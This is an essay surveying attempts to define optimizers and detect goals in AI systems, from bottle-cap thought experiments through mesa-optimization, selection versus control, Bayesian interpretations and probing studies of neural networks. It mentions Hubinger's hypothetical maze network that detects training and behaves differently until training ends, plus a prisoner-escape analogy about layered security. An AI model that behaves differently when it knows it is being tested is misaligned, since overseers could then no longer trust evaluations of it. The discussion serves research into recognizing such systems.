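A similar question arises for optimizers. Suppose a Go player has a chip in his brain that would put him to sleep if his opponent made any unusual move. The opponent makes none, and the player thinks hard and wins. He would have lost in nearly all changed circumstances, so he has very little breadth, even though the chip did nothing. A judge could treat the chip as part of his surroundings and test him with it switched off. That seems right for working out what he was trying to do, but someone betting on his next game should test him with it on.

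### Choosing and weighting the changes

The same system can have great breadth or almost none, depending on which changes the judge considers. Suppose a bottle stands on a desk for 1,000 days, and on 10 of them somebody tries to open it. If every day counts equally, the plastic cap succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the superintelligent cap 100 per cent. If only those 10 days count, the plastic cap's success rate is zero. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* likewise leaves the judge to choose the set of contexts. Judging retargetability also means considering changes to the system itself.

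Weighting circumstances by how often they occur favours boulders and bottle caps, because most circumstances are undemanding. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the choice of programming language and are tiny for nearly all complicated circumstances. Giving most weight to circumstances with opponents picks out the systems that would be hardest to stop, which is what someone assessing a dangerous AI most needs to know. But it can miss systems with several goals, such as a Go player who is trying to win but leaves the board when the building catches fire or his daughter asks him to stop.

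The judge should therefore include the list of changes and their weights in the frame. It helps to choose changes that affect how the system can reach the goal without giving it a good reason to abandon the goal.

### Verdicts on the standard cases

Each case in the table has one fixed goal. The last two columns give the results of Kenton and colleagues' test, first for the system alone and then for the system together with whatever produced it.

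| Case and goal | Succeeds against determined opposition | Adapts on its own | Adapts together with its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock: it lies by the path | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap: the water is in the bottle | No | No | Yes |
| Liver: its owner's bank balance is high | No | No | Not for money, but evolution adapts livers for survival |
| Ball in a valley: the ball is at the bottom | No, a barrier stops it | No | No |
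| Empty board: the board is empty | No, a block placed on it stays | No | No |
| Thermostat: the room is at the temperature on the dial | No | No | Yes |
| Go player: his side wins | Only if he is very strong | Yes | Yes |
| Go network that sees only the board: it wins | Only under the usual rules | No | Yes |

A definition that requires success fails to count an amateur who wins four games in ten as an optimizer. A definition that requires adaptation instead does count him, because if somebody tells him that the player with fewer points now wins, he starts giving points away, however clumsily.

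Requiring adaptation also helps identify the goals of people with false beliefs. If Alice presses a button without knowing that it destroys paintings, and would stop if she found out, then destroying paintings isn't her goal. The requirement also distinguishes a Go player who has bet his savings on his side winning from one who wants to win by himself. Both may make exactly the same moves until they hear that Shin, a stronger player, is ready to take over, but only the first would then give up his seat.

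## Looking inside for a search or a goal

Filan thinks a definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, because he wanted to recognise a dangerous program before anybody runs it. Telling a Go player that a stronger player is waiting is a harmless test, but running a dangerous program to test it could do harm.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on some objective, and that explicitly represents that objective. A satnav that compares routes by travel time is an optimizer in this sense, because it has a set of routes to search and a rule for scoring them.

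### Purpose and goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose (what somebody or something optimized it to do) from its goal (what the system itself optimizes for). A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search.

The liver and the ball in the valley both fail this test. The liver responds to what is in the blood but doesn't compare possible responses by their effect on a bank balance, or even on health, and the ball doesn't compare routes to the bottom. The judge can decide both cases without choosing a baseline or a list of changed circumstances.

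Definitions that look inside a system for a search or a goal also don't count it as an optimizer just because an observer can fit a goal to its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick arguably has a "behavioral objective", an objective an observer could infer from its behaviour, even if that is only to behave like a brick. But the brick doesn't use this objective to choose anything.

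Looking inside also gives the right verdict on people whose results are misleading. An amateur who compares moves by how likely they are to win is optimizing for winning, even if he loses or Shin is waiting behind him. Alice, whose button secretly destroys paintings, is optimizing for paintings if she chose to press it by comparing how many paintings she expected from each choice.

In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why he thinks behaviour isn't enough. Suppose engineers train a network on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the end. A network that heads for the end and one that heads for the arrow behave identically during training, but go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. The engineers could test for this by moving the arrow, but Hubinger adds that a network aiming for the arrow might detect that it is in training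 and go to the end of the maze until training is over. Testing it in more circumstances would then give the wrong answer unless the network failed to detect the test.

### What counts as a search

Read literally, even this definition counts too many systems as optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. But a typical classifier calculates a score for each label, such as 2.1 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and outputs the label with the highest score. This is arguably a search through possible outputs for the one that scores highest. AlphaGo's purely reactive policy network could count as an optimizer in the same way.

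Someone can still satisfy a definition that requires an internal search or goal by building in a goal that fits what the system already does. Suppose an engineer replaces a thermostat's rule, "heat if the room is colder than the dial", with a program that scores two options and picks the one with more points. When the room is colder than the dial, heating gets 1 point and switching off gets 0. Otherwise, the points are reversed. The thermostat behaves as before, but it now contains a set of options and an explicit score for each.

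One repair is to require that the score depend on each option's predicted outcome. A thermostat would then count if it simulated the next ten minutes with the heater on and with it off, and chose whichever brought the room closer to the setting. Another is to require that someone could replace the objective without changing the search, which is a form of retargetability. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether a search is necessary or sufficient for this.

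### People, reflexes and three prisoners

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Their example is the human brain, which evolution produced and which has its own goals. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that humans clearly don't meet the definition, because most of their optimization is implicit. In the comments on the post, its author suggests that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives, and that rules of thumb do most of the optimizing by producing this short list. Someone who enters every possible action and its cost in a spreadsheet would count as an optimizer, but someone looking for food might not.

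Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends partly on what "explicit" means. One commenter suggested that a person's objective might be encoded in the brain's connections. The author replied that an objective is explicit only if it would be easy to extract. By that standard, people could come to count as optimizers because tools for reading brains improved, even if their brains stayed the same.

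The other example is a small network that plays a game with chests and keys. The network appears to have the goal of collecting keys, but it may only be following a simple rule: move towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise move along the wall. A network that follows this rule can be very good at collecting keys that nobody wanted it to collect, yet it has no internal objective that someone could find and check to make it safe. Like Flint's definition, this definition misses programs that solve an optimization problem in a single step, because they never compare options.

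Another commenter answered the objection about humans by comparing three prisoners. The first thinks only about escape, the second would walk through an open door but never makes plans, and the third lives like the second but spends an hour a day working on an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. The second prisoner has a 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, chance of getting past all five. The third may find a way to make all five fail at once, so he is nearly as dangerous as the first.

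On this view, a system should count as an optimizer if explicit search accounts for any substantial part of its behaviour. This is a sensible repair that includes humans again, because nearly everybody plans sometimes. But it still excludes the network that collects keys and the drone, described by a critic of Flint, that conquers planets by reflex.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is and then try another, and only its final output matters. For example, an algorithm might try many settings for a neural network and keep the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. The missile can't try several paths and then choose the best one.

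A thermostat is a control process. Its dial may represent its target explicitly, but it responds to an error by a fixed rule and doesn't search. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without even an explicit target. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control, and Demski thinks it therefore excludes some powerful systems.

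A control process can contain a search. A chess program is a control process because it has to play each game well in one attempt, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

The table applies both concepts to the standard cases and to two programs. The first column uses the stricter kind of search, in which the scores depend on predicted results.

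| Case | Searches internally for a good option | Controls something |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Liver | No | Yes, the blood's chemistry, but not a bank balance |
| Ball in a valley | No | No |
| Empty board | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the room's temperature |
| Go player | Yes, when he compares moves | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network | No | Yes |
| Flint's square-root program | Yes | No, only its final answer matters |

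The distinction also affects how well we can measure optimization. For a selection process, the options and the objective are given, so we can compare the result with a randomly chosen option, roughly as Yudkowsky's measure does. For a controller, we have to decide what else the controller could have done, and its objective may not be written down anywhere inside it.

Demski tries several ways to define the line between selection and control exactly, and finds exceptions to each. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. His best candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, but natural selection doesn't fit, because every generation has to survive. He also considers whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. Someone could analyse a chess program as a controller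 when it plays a real opponent and as a selection process when it searches through moves.

One commenter on *Selection vs Control* proposed that every internal search is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another replied that a search depends on the system's model of the world and may achieve nothing if that model is wrong. So a definition based on search and a definition based on results each count systems that the other leaves out.

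### Reading internal states as beliefs

A mechanistic definition can require that the system's internal states behave like beliefs, instead of requiring a search. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign each internal state of a machine a belief, which gives a probability for each way the outside world might be. After each input, the belief assigned to the machine's new state must be the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' theorem.

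One of their examples is a counter that goes up for one kind of observation and down for another. Suppose it goes up when a coin lands heads and down when it lands tails, and the coin is either coin A, which lands heads two times in three, or coin B, which lands heads one time in three. We can read a count of n as the belief that the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of coin A. At a count of 3, the odds are 8 to 1. If the coin then lands tails, the count drops to 2 and the odds to 4 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires.

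But if the same counter hung above a shop door, going up when somebody entered and down when somebody left, we could read its state as a belief about how many people are inside. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can have several consistent interpretations and that we can't tell from its internal workings which is correct. They suggest that its designer's intentions or evolutionary history might determine this. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to be uncertain about and the belief never changes.

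Biehl and Virgo add a goal. If m is an internal state, ψ(m) the belief assigned to it and ω(m) the machine's output in that state, then

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)),

where π\* gives the best action for each belief. The goal and the world that the beliefs are about exist only in the interpretation, so a judge can make both to measure for any deterministic machine with a finite number of possible inputs. First, let the imagined world be a copy of the machine, which changes with each input as the machine does, and let the inputs arrive at random. In every state, the machine is then certain, and right, about the state of this imagined world. Second, let the reward be 1 for the output that the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. Both conditions now hold. A rock that lies still unless someone kicks it passes as an agent with accurate beliefs about an imaginary rock.

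The definition also excludes systems for poor reasons. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state of a machine can follow every other after any input, all its states must have the same belief. Their proof carries over to Biehl and Virgo's definition, where a single belief allows only a single output. Suppose a fault gives a thermostat a one-in-a-billion chance each second of ending up in the wrong setting. Either setting can then follow any input, so the thermostat fails the definition because it heats in one setting and not in the other. Without the fault, it would pass. Biehl and Virgo note that their framework requires exact updating by Bayes' theorem and leaves out approximations, which real devices can hardly avoid.

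*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, returns to behaviour and interprets only what an observer can see of a system from outside.

### Looking for goals in neural networks

Nobody writes a neural network's internal states by hand, so researchers have tried to detect goals in them with probes. A probe is a second, usually smaller, program that learns to predict some property of the network from those states.

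In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera started with policies in small artificial environments. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by solving for a randomly chosen goal, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from solving for a goal, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They trained classifiers on 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed where it was. Using this feature helps exclude rocks, but it could also exclude a guard who stays at a door on purpose.

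Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera chose this contrast because solving for a reward that is zero almost everywhere should produce far-sighted policies. But learning from one random token doesn't give a model a more distant goal, so the classifier may have detected how much feedback the model received in training.

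In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether probes could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly and that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, though they concede that the kind of probe they used may explain the result.

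This test is too simple to show much more than that these probes failed. A network's weights determine everything it does, so unless the two tasks happen to require the same answers, anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both. The weights must therefore contain that information, though it may be in a form that is hard for a probe to use. For example, the units in a hidden layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, and each order gives a different list of weights. For a linear network, multiplying the layers together would remove these differences. The "goals" in this experiment are also tasks that the networks were trained for, which Hubinger and colleagues would call purposes, and the networks may not have had goals of their own.

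Arghal and colleagues combined their behavioural tests with probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's rough map of each grid. The probes predicted what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a move. A small neural network got about 70 per cent of the squares right, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The probe's best guesses for the goal and for the model's position were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

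If the model uses this map, the map should help explain its moves. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87 per cent were optimal in the real grid, so the map predicted its moves slightly less well than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the goal and one for the model. More than half of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the map, but two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid, so even a bad map would make some of these moves look right by chance.

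They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves at once. After the model finished reasoning, the best probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because a path often continues in the same direction for several squares.

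These results are evidence that the model represents its surroundings and some information about its route. They are weaker evidence that it has a goal, since a model told to avoid the goal square would also need to represent that square's location. A better test would be to change the representation and see whether the moves change. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before its answer. Replacing all the activity where the model reads the grid is much like showing it a different grid, so this doesn't reveal which part of the network, if any, holds the goal.

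### Is there a fact to find?

In a later review of his post about bottle caps, Filan still held that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He also conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted. The definition based on search comes closest, but it can't yet be checked mechanically, because whether an image classifier counts as an optimizer depends on what the person applying the definition means by a search.

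Rajcic and Søgaard hold that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well a system fits somebody's framework for describing it. Abel and colleagues say something similar about agency. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system, because the same goal can take very different internal forms. But programs can also sort a list in many different ways, and whether a program sorts lists is still a fact about it. The variety is a practical problem, because it makes one probe unlikely to work for every network.

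They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, although it is really directed at cheese. This example seems to support Filan. Someone who has looked inside the mouse and found "yellow" can predict what it will do if there is a yellow ball in the grid, which isn't possible from knowing only that the mouse always finds the cheese.

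Rajcic and Søgaard cite a harder case from neuroscience, in which mice seem to learn a task by tracking their progress, without representing a particular goal. If AI systems work like this, a search for a stored goal will find nothing, even in a system that reliably reaches a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations instead. This would help with such systems, but not with Hubinger's network, which heads for the end of the maze only during training.

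Filan's position would benefit greatly from a blind test. One team would train networks to pursue various goals, including some that differ from the reward, and a second team would try to identify the goals from the weights alone. The second team would then edit the goal it found in each network and predict what the network would do in a new situation. Its method should also give the same result for two programs that run the same algorithm in different code.

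Repeated failure in such tests would support Rajcic and Søgaard's view, but only weakly, because better tools might succeed later. The evidence would be stronger if two frameworks attributed different goals to the same system and predicted its behavior equally well in every situation and after every internal change. Both goals would have to be short and chosen in advance, to rule out goals tailored to fit the results.
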